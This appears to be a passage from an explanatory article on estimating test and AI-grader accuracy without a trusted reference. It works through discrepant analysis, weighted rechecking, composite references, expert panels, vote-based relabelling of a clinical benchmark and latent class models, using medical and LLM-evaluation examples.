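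AI evaluators can meet this requirement more easily than doctors, because patients may refuse a biopsy, while an evaluator can choose which questions to check at random. But every group of questions must have some chance of selection. Discrepant analysis gives the agreements no chance, and no weighting can correct the result because the weights would require dividing by zero.

### Rechecking 106 of the FDA's 220 people

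The FDA suggests two designs for studies in which testing everyone with the reference standard is impractical. Researchers can apply it to a random subset of everyone, or to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Here is the second design applied to the FDA's 220 people, with checks on all 9 disagreements, all 40 double positives and a random third of the 171 double negatives:

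| Group | People | Checked | Ill among the checked | Weight | Estimated ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 40 | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the comparator positive | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tests negative | 171 | 57 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The two ill people among the 57 count as six, which brings the estimated number of ill people to 51. The new test found 44 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 86.3%, which is the true value. Resolving only the disagreements gave 97.8%. The estimated specificity, 168/169, is also correct. The study needed 106 checks instead of 220.

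Without the weights, the researchers would pool the 106 checked people, count 47 as ill, and get a biased sensitivity of 44/47, or 93.6%.

The example also depends on finding exactly two ill people among the 57, which would happen in about a third of random samples. The estimated sensitivity would be 91.7% if the sample contained one ill person and 81.5% if it contained three. About 8% of samples would contain none, and the estimate would then be 97.8%, the same as if nobody had checked the double negatives. Over many samples, the estimates average 86.7%, so the design has almost no bias, but a single study of this size can be several percentage points off.

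### Checking 200 agreements on a benchmark

In the invented benchmark, rechecking model A's 135 disagreements with the key raised its score to 90.0%, above its true accuracy of 88.5%. On their own, these checks establish very little about the other 865 questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of accuracies that a set of checks leaves possible. Here the range runs from 3.5%, if model A and the key are both wrong on every question where they agree, up to the repaired score of 90.0%, if they are both right on all of them.

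Suppose the expert also checks 200 of the 865 agreements, chosen at random. The key is wrong in 15 of the 865, so the expert will find three or four wrong keys on average. Each one found represents 865/200, or about 4.3, wrong keys among all the agreements. Finding three gives an estimate of 13 hidden errors and an accuracy of 88.7%, while finding four gives 17 and 88.3%.

The standard error of the estimate is 0.7 points. An expert who found three errors could be 95% confident that the agreements contain between 4 and 34 errors in total, which puts model A's accuracy on these 1,000 questions between 86.6% and 89.6%. That range is wide, but checking 335 questions chosen at random from the whole benchmark would give a standard error of 1.4 points, twice as large. Checking all the disagreements removes any uncertainty about the questions where errors are most common.

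If the expert finds no errors among the 200, there could still be some among the other 665. A common approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of checks. That is 1.5% here, or 13 questions. An exact calculation, which takes into account that the expert has checked nearly a quarter of the agreements, lowers the limit to 11. The table shows how the results depend on the number of checks:

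| Agreements checked | Hidden errors found, on average | Standard error of accuracy | Most hidden errors possible if none found (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 1.6 points | 48 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.1 points | 24 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.7 points | 11 |
| 400 | 6.9 | 0.4 points | 4 |

If 50 checks find no errors, a bias of almost five points is still possible. Even 400 checks may not be enough to distinguish two models whose scores are half a point apart.

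The same checks can correct other models' scores. Model B, which is as accurate as model A, scored about 88.0% on the repaired key. On the 15 questions with hidden errors, it gave the true answer to about nine and repeated the key's error on about four. Correcting for these questions raises model B's score by half a point on average and lowers model A's by 1.5 points, so both return to 88.5% and model A loses the advantage it gained from the choice of questions.

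### When the checker is also wrong

The FDA guidance notes that checking some of the agreements is not enough unless the resolver is a reference standard. Weighting multiplies the resolver's mistakes along with its correct findings.

Suppose the expert wrongly rejects 2% of the correct keys. Among 200 agreements, that adds about four false errors to the three or four real ones, and the estimated number of hidden errors rises from 15 to about 32. A second expert could quickly recheck these seven or eight questions. This would remove most of the false errors but would not find any real ones that the first expert missed.

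Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the checkers' sensitivity and specificity can correct for their mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen formula. If these rates are unknown, a single fallible label per question is generally not enough to determine the model's accuracy. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues have a similar reservation about medical studies that send a sample of agreements to an imperfect resolver, and call for more research into whether this removes, or even reduces, the bias of discrepant analysis.

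### How to divide the checking budget

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out estimates and standard errors for designs that check a sample from each group. Their method requires a perfect resolver but doesn't assume that the two tests' errors are independent. In their invented example, an index test and a reference test agree on 2,200 of 3,000 specimens, and the resolver checks 200 from each of the four groups:

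| Index test | Reference test | Specimens | Checked | Truly positive among the checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 200 | 80 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 200 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 200 | 30 |

The index test's apparent sensitivity is 90%, and the weighted estimate is 95.6%. The paper calculates that these 800 checks estimate sensitivity as precisely as checking about 1,450 randomly chosen specimens would.

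Even so, moving some checks from the specimens that were positive on the index test to the double negatives would have given a more precise estimate of sensitivity than checking equal numbers. Nearly all the uncertainty from incomplete checking comes from the 200 double negatives that the resolver didn't check, since each could be a missed case.

A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the best division for estimating a model's accuracy. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to

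size of the group × √[share correct × (1 − share correct)]

The square root is largest when half the answers in a group are correct and shrinks as they become mostly correct or mostly incorrect. Model A gave the true answer on 26% of its disagreements with the key and 98% of its agreements. For a total of 335 checks, the rule assigns about 115 to the disagreements and 220 to the agreements. The agreements get more checks because there are so many of them, even though few contain errors. Checking all 135 disagreements and 200 agreements is almost as precise.

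Choi and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the checks when the groups are based on a model's stated confidence in its answers. They used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, of which 80.5% were correct, and simulated 5,000 audits for each method. With 200 checks, the typical error was

- 4.6 points when every confidence group got the same number of checks,
- 2.5 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size,
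- 2.4 points under Neyman's rule, using the true share correct in each group.

A simple random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Checking equal numbers from each group did worse because GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers with similar confidence, so many checks went to small groups that hardly affect the total. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size was nearly as good as Neyman's rule and doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

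An evaluator who wants to use Neyman's rule can estimate the shares from a small pilot sample. Choi and colleagues describe a version with ten pilot checks per group. If the pilot found no errors in a group, the rule would give that group no more checks, so they add half an imaginary correct answer and half an imaginary wrong one to each group's results. The final calculation has to treat the pilot checks separately from the later ones, because the pilot's results influenced how many later checks each group received.

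A few trusted checks can also support a statistical model that estimates the status of the unchecked cases. According to the US National Institutes of Health summary *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found that such models give very different estimates of the tests' error rates depending on how the errors are assumed to be related. When even a small percentage of cases had a trusted result, the estimates hardly depended on that assumption.

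### Calibration sets chosen by the judge's verdicts

The same bias can affect the calibration set for an LLM judge. Evaluators often want enough examples of each verdict, so they label equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. This design is reasonable, but they can't calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly from the resulting table.

Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 answers, 30 of them correctly, and misses none that it should have flagged. Its false positive rate is 10/970, or 1.0%. An evaluator has humans label the 40 flagged answers and a random 40 of the others. The judge flagged 10 of the 50 answers that the humans label negative, so its false positive rate appears to be 20%. With that rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts the observed flag rate of 4% into an estimated prevalence of −20%.

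Weighting solves the problem. Counting each of the 40 unflagged answers as 24 brings the false positive rate back to 1.0% and the corrected rate to the true 3.0%. The evaluator can also get 3.0% without using the error rates, by adding 75% of the 4% that the judge flagged to 0% of the 96% that it didn't.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2026) told 16 language models to act as professionals, such as a neurosurgeon, and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. An LLM judge decided whether each answer acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. For the neurosurgeon role, it found this acknowledgement in only 3.8% of answers to the first question.

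Diep labelled 200 answers to check the judge, without seeing its verdicts. But the sampling procedure had used those verdicts. Within the professional roles, it aimed for equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts, although the judge had found acknowledgements in only about 36% of all answers in those roles. The judge was wrong on 7 of the 87 answers that Diep labelled negative. A Bayesian calculation from these counts put the average false positive rate at 9.0%, and the corrected rate for the neurosurgeon was −5.9%.

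The judge's false positive rate on the neurosurgeon answers is very unlikely to have been 9.0%, since it flagged only 3.8% of them. How the sample was chosen may explain the discrepancy, or the judge may have made fewer errors on these answers than on others. Diep warns that the error rates don't represent all the answers because of how the sample was selected, and keeps the uncorrected rates as the main results. The labels couldn't be weighted afterwards because each answer's chance of selection can't be determined from the saved files. An evaluator who records these chances when drawing the sample avoids this problem.

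Choosing difficult cases has a similar effect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. One audit deliberately included many difficult replies, and another took equal numbers from each model and type of prompt. For replies to a neutral follow-up prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in the first audit and 96% in the second. Neither figure is precise, because the second is based on only 24 flags and the reference labels came from another language model. But the first audit was designed to find failures, so its unweighted results can't show how often the scorer is right in ordinary use.

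### Hiding the answers from the checker

Random selection doesn't help if the expert simply accepts the answer on the screen, which looks reliable when the model and the key agree. If the expert accepted half of the hidden errors, 200 checks would find fewer than two on average instead of three or four. The estimated accuracy of model A would then be about 89.3%, so only half of the remaining bias would be removed.

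The expert should therefore answer the question without seeing the model's answer or the key. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of diagnosis in an emergency intensive care unit, three senior specialists diagnosed each case independently, without seeing the models' diagnoses, and a wider group of doctors settled any disagreements. *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency*, a guide to reviewing diagnoses and outcomes in clinical studies, recommends that committee members work as independently as possible.

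A grader has to see a free-text answer to grade it, but the evaluator can still hide which model wrote it and what the automatic judge decided. Crayton withheld the automatic labels from the two language models that provided the reference labels, and Diep did the same with the people who provided the human labels.

It also helps to hide from the expert why each question is being checked. An expert who knows that every question on the list was chosen because of a disagreement may expect the key to be wrong. Mixing in the randomly chosen agreements and shuffling the list removes that clue.

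Blinding makes each check slower, because solving a hard mathematics problem from scratch takes much longer than reading a proposed solution. Blinded experts may also make errors that a glance at the key would have prevented. An evaluator can have the expert record an answer first, then show the model's answer and the key, unlabeled, and allow a revision. Keeping both versions lets the evaluator count how often the expert changed an answer after seeing the others.

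## Do several flawed references combine into a sound one?

Rechecking works only if the resolver is nearly always right. For many conditions no such test exists, but researchers have several imperfect ones and can run them all on every patient. They can combine the results by a rule fixed in advance, which makes a composite reference standard, or ask a panel of experts to decide each case. The combination can be much more accurate than any single reference if their errors are independent, but only slightly more accurate if they tend to be wrong about the same people.

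### Either, both or a majority

*Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes an evaluation of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. Culture probably missed some cases, and the researchers thought microscopy would find more, so they counted a patient as infected if either was positive. In a true composite, every patient is meant to get the same component tests, and the same results always lead to the same diagnosis. A test can be skipped without harm only if it can't change the diagnosis, as with microscopy here when a patient's culture is already positive.

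Suppose two reference tests each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent. If the composite is positive when either test is positive, it misses an ill person only when both tests do, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so its sensitivity is 96%. But a healthy person must test negative on both to be classified correctly, so its specificity is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. If both results must be positive, sensitivity falls to 64% and specificity rises to 99.75%.

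With three such tests, a majority vote improves both sensitivity and specificity. It detects illness if all three tests do (0.8³) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), which gives a sensitivity of 89.6%. The same calculation for healthy people gives a specificity of 99.3%.

The table shows what each reference would do to the estimated accuracy of the earlier index test, whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. In the last two columns, the first figure is apparent sensitivity and the second is apparent specificity:

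| Reference | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Index test at 10% prevalence | Index test at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 95% | 62.6% and 92.9% | 89.7% and 79.3% |
| Either of two | 96% | 90.25% | 52.0% and 94.6% | 86.7% and 91.2% |
| Both of two | 64% | 99.75% | 91.9% and 91.5% | 94.6% and 71.1% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 99.3% | 88.9% and 94.0% | 94.3% and 86.5% |

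At 10% prevalence, the "either positive" rule finds 96 of 100 ill people but labels about 88 of 900 healthy people as ill. These false positives make the index test's apparent sensitivity lower than it would be with a single reference test.

Adding tests to this rule makes the problem worse. With five tests, the composite finds practically every ill person, but its specificity is 77% and the index test's apparent sensitivity is 35%. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) shows that an "either positive" composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's.

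### When the references share errors

Now suppose that the three references tend to be wrong about the same people. Each still misses 20 of 100 ill people and gives false positives for 45 of 900 healthy people. But all three miss the same 16 ill people, perhaps because their infections are mild, and all three give false positives for the same 36 healthy people. The remaining errors are independent.

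The majority vote now has a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 96.0%. The two extra tests add 3.4 points of sensitivity instead of 9.6, and one point of specificity instead of 4.3. Against this composite, the index test's apparent sensitivity is 67.7%, which is not much closer to its true sensitivity of 95% than the 62.6% measured against a single reference.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues therefore recommend components that measure different biological aspects of a disease. They also suggest that whoever reads one test should not see the results of the others if those results could influence the reading.

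A composite can also share errors with the index test, which makes the index test look better. The size of this effect depends on the rule for combining components. Subtil and colleagues work out the case where the index test's errors are related to those of only one of two components. Suppose the other component has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Under "either positive", only 20% of the covariance between the index test and the first component remains among ill people, because an ill person missed by the first component still counts as ill if the other is positive. Among healthy people 95% of it remains, because a correct negative on the other component can't cancel a false positive. Under "both positive", 80% remains among ill people and 5% among healthy people. A researcher who expects shared false positives therefore has a reason to require two positive results.

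### Leaving the index test out of the rule

Including the index test in the composite causes incorporation bias, as in discrepant analysis. Under an "either positive" rule, everyone who is positive on the index test counts as ill, so its apparent specificity is 100% however bad the test is. Under a "both positive" rule, its apparent sensitivity is 100%, because only people who are positive on the index test can count as ill.

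The problem is harder to see with a majority vote. Suppose the vote combines a coin flip with two independent references, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 10% prevalence, the coin's apparent sensitivity is 73.5% and its apparent specificity is 53.4%. Whenever the two references disagree, the coin decides the majority, so the study counts its result as correct.

This majority vote classifies everyone exactly as discrepant analysis does. If the index test and one reference agree, they form a majority. If they disagree, the other reference decides, as a resolver would.

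### The patient-infected-status algorithm

Researchers evaluating chlamydia tests developed a composite reference, the patient-infected-status algorithm, partly to avoid the bias of discrepant analysis. In its simplest version, each patient receives four combinations of test and specimen, such as two amplification tests on both a swab and urine, and counts as infected if two or more results are positive. Estimates from this algorithm have appeared in FDA-approved package inserts.

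*Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) compares two versions of the algorithm with other methods on simulated data, where the true values are known. In one series of scenarios, no 95% confidence interval for sensitivity or prevalence contained the true value. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity also changed markedly with prevalence. The paper recommends against using the algorithm to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

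The rule can fail even though requiring two positives out of four sounds strict. With four independent comparators, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the rule would have 97.3% sensitivity and 98.6% specificity. The index test, with a true sensitivity of 95%, would still appear to have a sensitivity of 84.7% at 10% prevalence and 57.8% at 2%.

However, the comparators are unlikely to be independent. If each of two tests always gave the same result on the swab as on the urine, a false positive from one test would produce both of the positive results needed. The rule would then be equivalent to "either test positive", and at 10% prevalence the index test's apparent sensitivity would drop to 52.0%. These error rates are invented, and good amplification tests have fewer false positives, but losing independence would have the same kind of effect.

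Two different amplification tests may also share errors. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* treats two of them as possibly correlated because they target the same biological mechanism. If the index test is a third test of this kind, it may share the comparators' errors and appear more accurate than it is. The algorithm can therefore bias results in either direction.

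The algorithm also discards information. With the four independent comparators at 10% prevalence, only 56% of people with exactly two positive results are infected, compared with nearly everyone who has four, but the algorithm counts both groups as definitely infected. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) attributes the problems of composites in general to classifying people and then ignoring the uncertainty.

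In *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues (2019) reviewed nine studies that used patient infection status to compare vaginal specimens with cervical or urine specimens. Definitions of infection status varied so much that they did not pool the results. They rated the definition at high risk of bias in eight of the nine studies, because it was unclear, included the vaginal specimens under evaluation, or both. Six studies also used discrepant analysis.

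Using several body sites creates another problem. If a woman has bacteria in her cervix but none in her urine, she counts as infected, and a urine test that correctly finds no bacteria counts as having missed an infection.

### Expert panels

A fixed rule can use only the few results written into it. An expert panel can also consider a patient's history, scans and later illness, and can interpret each result in the light of the others. The drawback is that another panel might decide differently.

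*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used panels. Of the 63 that gave the number of members, 47 had only two or three. Two people can't form a majority when they disagree, so a study with a two-person panel needs another way to settle the case. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how they handled disagreements. Overall, 83% left out key details that another team would need to repeat the procedure.

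Panels, like composites, raise the question of whether to include the index test's result. In 23 of the studies the panel did not see that result, while in 21 it saw all the available data. Bertens and colleagues point out that hiding the result has a drawback too, because a panel with less information may make more wrong diagnoses. In two studies the panel diagnosed each patient first without the index test's result and then with it, which shows how much the result influenced the diagnosis.

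The arithmetic of majority voting applies to a panel only if its members judge independently. Most panels in the review decided together in a meeting. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can sway such meetings. If two members always defer to a third, the panel is no more accurate than that person.

Even large panels of independent experts leave some cases undecided. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists separately examined images of 792 skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5%, and a majority agreed on another 37.4%. The most experienced pathologist chose the label for the remaining 72 lesions (9.1%), so the reference for the hardest cases was one person's opinion.

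In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency physicians read heart tracings without seeing the AI system's output, and a cardiologist decided the cases where they reached no majority. As an additional safeguard, the cardiologist reviewed a random sample of the tracings that the majority had called negative, which could reveal positive cases that most of the panel had missed.

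### A composite and a latent class model for the same patients

In *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis*, Luzón-García, Navarro and colleagues (2025) used two methods to evaluate tests for urogenital schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, in 56 migrants from West Africa at a hospital in Spain. The usual reference is urine microscopy for the parasite's eggs, which misses light infections.

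The study's composite reference counted people as infected if microscopy found eggs in their urine or if at least two of three antibody tests were positive. By this rule, 35 people (62.5%) were infected. Latent class analysis, which estimates infection status and the tests' error rates together, classified 24 people (42.9%) as infected, the same 24 who had eggs in their urine. The two methods disagreed about 11 of the 56 people, but the study calls their agreement substantial, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.62.

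The disagreement had a large effect on the tests' estimated specificity:

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, composite | Sensitivity, latent class | Specificity, composite | Specificity, latent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test (ICT) | 97.1% | 100% | 81% | 56% |
| NovaLisa | 88.6% | 100% | 90% | 72% |
| Sh-TSP-2, serum | 71.4% | 79.2% | 90% | 75% |

The 11 people had no visible eggs but were positive on at least two antibody tests. They may have had light infections, since the researchers examined only one urine sample from each person. They may also have had past infections, because antibodies can remain for years after treatment.

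Neither method is conclusive. The composite included the antibody tests under evaluation, so a false positive shared by two of them counted as an infection that both had found. Luzón-García and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias. The latent class model implied that microscopy never misses an infection, although the study chose not to rely on microscopy because it can miss them. Luzón-García and colleagues suggest that the small sample, and the fact that most of the tests measured antibodies, may have affected the model.

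### Rebuilding a benchmark's labels by vote

AI researchers can build a composite cheaply by asking language models to answer each question several times and taking a vote. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) did this for MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a measure of kidney function, from a written case. The original labels also came partly from a model, GPT-4, which extracted the facts from each case before a script calculated the score.

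Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of the 1,047 test questions, with web search and code execution but without access to the original label. They accepted a new label if at least four of the five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was very close. This resolved 887 questions. On 220 of them the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and on another 66 the runs agreed that the case did not contain enough information for an answer. They conclude that at least 27.3% of the original labels (286 of 1,047) are likely wrong.

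Three doctors then recalculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed questions. Each question went to one doctor, who saw neither label. The doctors' answers matched the new labels on 37 questions (74%) and the original labels on 10 (20%). The new labels are clearly better on these questions, but 27.3% is not a strict minimum for the share of original labels that are wrong. If the original labels were right on a fifth of all 286 disputed questions, about 229 original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the benchmark, plus any errors among the other questions.

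The doctors' check also gives some idea of how often the runs shared an error. If each run was right 80% of the time and the runs made errors independently, only about 8 of the 887 new labels would be wrong, even if mistaken runs always gave the same number. This is because four or more runs would rarely be wrong on the same question. The doctors disagreed with 13 new labels in a sample of 50. Some of these may be the doctors' own mistakes or ambiguous cases, but independent errors by the runs are unlikely to explain most of them.

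Voting on a number filters out random errors better than voting on yes or no, because independent mistakes usually produce different numbers and leave a question without a majority. When four runs agree on the same wrong number, their errors probably have a common cause, such as the same misreading of a scoring rule. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't catch such errors, since all five voters are the same model with the same instructions. Where the doctors' answers exposed a systematic mistake, the researchers also corrected the labels of other questions about the same score.

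The doctors did not review any of the 601 questions where the vote matched the original label, so errors that Gemini shared with the original labels could remain in those questions. An earlier audit had flagged 26.6% of the original labels, close to the 27.3% from the vote, but it also used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of different models would be more independent, but not fully, because Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors also overlap.

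On the 887 resolved questions, four recent models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. Part of the increase could come from errors that these models share with Gemini, but much of it is probably real, because training on the new labels also gave better results. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of labels. On the 50 questions that doctors had answered, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% late in training, and the other averaged 38.4%.

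The remaining 160 questions, about 15% of the test set, had no new label. Ye and colleagues describe them as hard cases and left them out when scoring the models. This makes the benchmark easier. A model that was right on 85% of the resolved questions and half of the 160 would score 85% if the 160 were left out and about 80% if they were included. Keeping their original labels would avoid this but would also keep the errors in those labels. Doctors could instead answer all 160, which would take about three times as many reviews as the 50 they completed.

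## How can accuracy be estimated with no trusted reference?

Latent class analysis treats each person's true status as unknown, or latent, and finds the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of test results occurs. A majority vote, by contrast, gives every test equal weight and treats the majority result as the truth.

Accuracy can be estimated without a trusted reference, but this requires an assumption about errors, usually conditional independence, which means that the tests' errors are unrelated among people with the same true status. Under this assumption, two tests can agree more often than chance only because both results depend on that status, so the amount of extra agreement is evidence of how accurate the tests are.

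### Why two tests are not enough

With two tests, the share of people who should be positive on both is

both positive = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

and similar formulas give the other three combinations. They contain five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. The two-by-two table has four counts, but they must add up to the number of people in the study, so only three can vary freely. Three numbers can't determine five unknowns.

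In the earlier 1,000-person table, 86.4 people were positive on both tests, 53.6 only on the index test, 21.6 only on the reference, and 838.4 on neither. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly:

| Explanation | Prevalence | Index test | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests make errors (the truth) | 10.0% | 95% and 95% | 90% and 98% |
| The reference is perfect | 10.8% | 80.0% and 94.0% | 100% and 100% |
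| The index test is perfect | 14.0% | 100% and 100% | 61.7% and 97.5% |

The first figure in each pair is sensitivity and the second is specificity. All three explanations predict the same proportions, so testing a million people instead of 1,000 would not help to choose between them. This means the error rates are not identifiable from this kind of data.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews ways around this problem. Researchers can fix some of the unknowns in advance. Staquet's correction fixes two by taking the reference's sensitivity and specificity as known. Goldberg and Wittes instead assumed that mammography and physical examination never gave false positives when screening for breast cancer, which left three unknowns for three data points.

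The alternative is to collect more data:

| Design | Unknowns | Free data points |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |

Each extra test adds two unknowns but doubles the number of possible combinations of results. With four tests, six degrees of freedom are left over, which researchers can use to check how well the model fits.

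### Three graders and 1,000 answers

Suppose three graders mark the same 1,000 answers, and nobody knows which answers are correct. An evaluator sees only the first four columns of this table. The last column gives the hidden truth:

| Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Answers | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 255 | 252 |
| Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 115 | 108 |
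| Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | 75 | 63 |
| Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | 55 | 27 |
| Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | 55 | 28 |
| Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 75 | 12 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 115 | 7 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 255 | 3 |

Each grader accepts 500 answers. If A's and B's verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 25% of the answers, but they both accept 37%. The difference, 0.12, is the covariance of their verdicts. The same calculation gives 0.08 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C.

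When errors are conditionally independent,

covariance of graders i and j = p(1 − p) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

where p is the share of answers that are correct and J is Youden's J, the gap between a grader's chances of accepting a correct answer and a wrong one. Two graders' verdicts move together only as far as both follow the truth, hence the product. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the truth varies. If every answer were correct, it would be zero, and even excellent graders would agree no more than chance predicts.

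Suppose for now that half the answers are correct, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing each covariance by 0.25 gives

- J_A × J_B = 0.48
- J_A × J_C = 0.32
- J_B × J_C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives J_A² = 0.64, so J_A is 0.8, which makes J_B 0.6 and J_C 0.4. Grader A accepts half of all answers and is 80 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, so it must accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 90% for A, both 80% for B and both 70% for C.

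The covariances alone don't establish that half the answers are correct. If 40% were correct and the graders' J values were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.41, every pair of graders would still agree exactly as often. The seventh data point, the number of answers all three graders accept, distinguishes the two cases. It would be about 265 if 40% were correct, but it is 255.

That is a small difference to base an estimate on. With 1,000 answers and fully independent errors, the 95% margin of error for the share correct is about ±7 percentage points. An evaluator could get the same precision from about 180 answers graded without error. Identifiability means that unlimited data would give a unique answer, but an estimate from a limited sample can still be imprecise.

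Once the error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular answer is correct. Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012), in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, state the formula for any number of independent tests:

probability correct = p × (chance of these verdicts if correct) / [p × (chance if correct) + (1 − p) × (chance if wrong)]

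If A accepts an answer and B and C reject it, the chance of those verdicts is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for a wrong one. The answer has a 49% chance of being correct. A majority vote would mark it wrong, even though A's verdict is almost as strong evidence as the other two combined.

### Why the labels can be swapped

The calculation above gave J_A² = 0.64, so J_A could be −0.8 as well as 0.8. If all three J values change sign, every product of two stays the same. The data therefore fit equally well if A accepts 10% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, and B and C are also worse than chance. This second solution swaps the labels "correct" and "wrong", so it also changes the estimated share of correct answers from p to 1 − p.

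No amount of data can exclude it, so researchers assume that the graders are better than chance. They need to assume this of only one informative grader, because the signs of the covariances then determine whether each of the others is better than chance. If A is better than chance and B's verdicts tend to match A's, B must be better than chance too.

Three graders are also not enough if one of them is guessing. That grader has a J of zero and therefore zero covariance with the other two, which leaves the evaluator with two useful graders and too few data points to estimate their accuracy.

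### Three readers of chest X-rays

Walter and Irwig apply the three-test model to X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, exactly two found it in 42, one in 103, and none in 1,513.

The table compares the latent class estimates with those from treating the majority opinion as the truth:

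| | Majority opinion | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Cases missed by reader 1 | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Cases missed by reader 2 | 25.0% | 35.6% |
| Cases missed by reader 3 | 15.8% | 25.1% |

The majority opinion makes all three readers look better because it never counts a case that only one reader found. The latent class model counts such cases in proportion to their estimated probability of being real. It estimates that a man has about a 27% chance of having the condition if only reader 1 called him positive, but about a 6% chance if only reader 2 did, because reader 2 gave false positives for 3.5% of healthy men, compared with about 1% for each of the others.

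These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for reader 1's miss rate is 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±22 points. The study had almost 1,700 participants, but few of the men had the condition, so it provided little evidence about how often each reader missed it. Walter and Irwig also caution that reader 2 might not be less skilled than the others. Reader 2 may have used a different threshold, or readers 1 and 3 may have shared errors, which would break the independence assumption.

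A latent class model and a composite reference can agree closely. Beltrame, Guerriero and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, used both on 373 patients, mostly recent asylum seekers from Africa, who had been tested with microscopy and four commercial tests. The two methods classified the patients almost identically, with a kappa of 0.92, compared with 0.62 in the smaller Spanish study of the same disease. Both found that a rapid antibody test was the most sensitive, at 96%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both methods used the same test results and three of the four commercial tests detected antibodies.

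### A second population in place of a third test

Researchers often have only two tests. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two are enough if researchers run both tests in each of two populations with different prevalences. Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine test.

We can see why this works by running the two tests from the 1,000-person example in a second population, where half the people are ill:

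| Prevalence | Both positive | Only index test positive | Only reference positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.4 | 53.6 | 21.6 | 838.4 |
| 50% | 428 | 72 | 32 | 468 |

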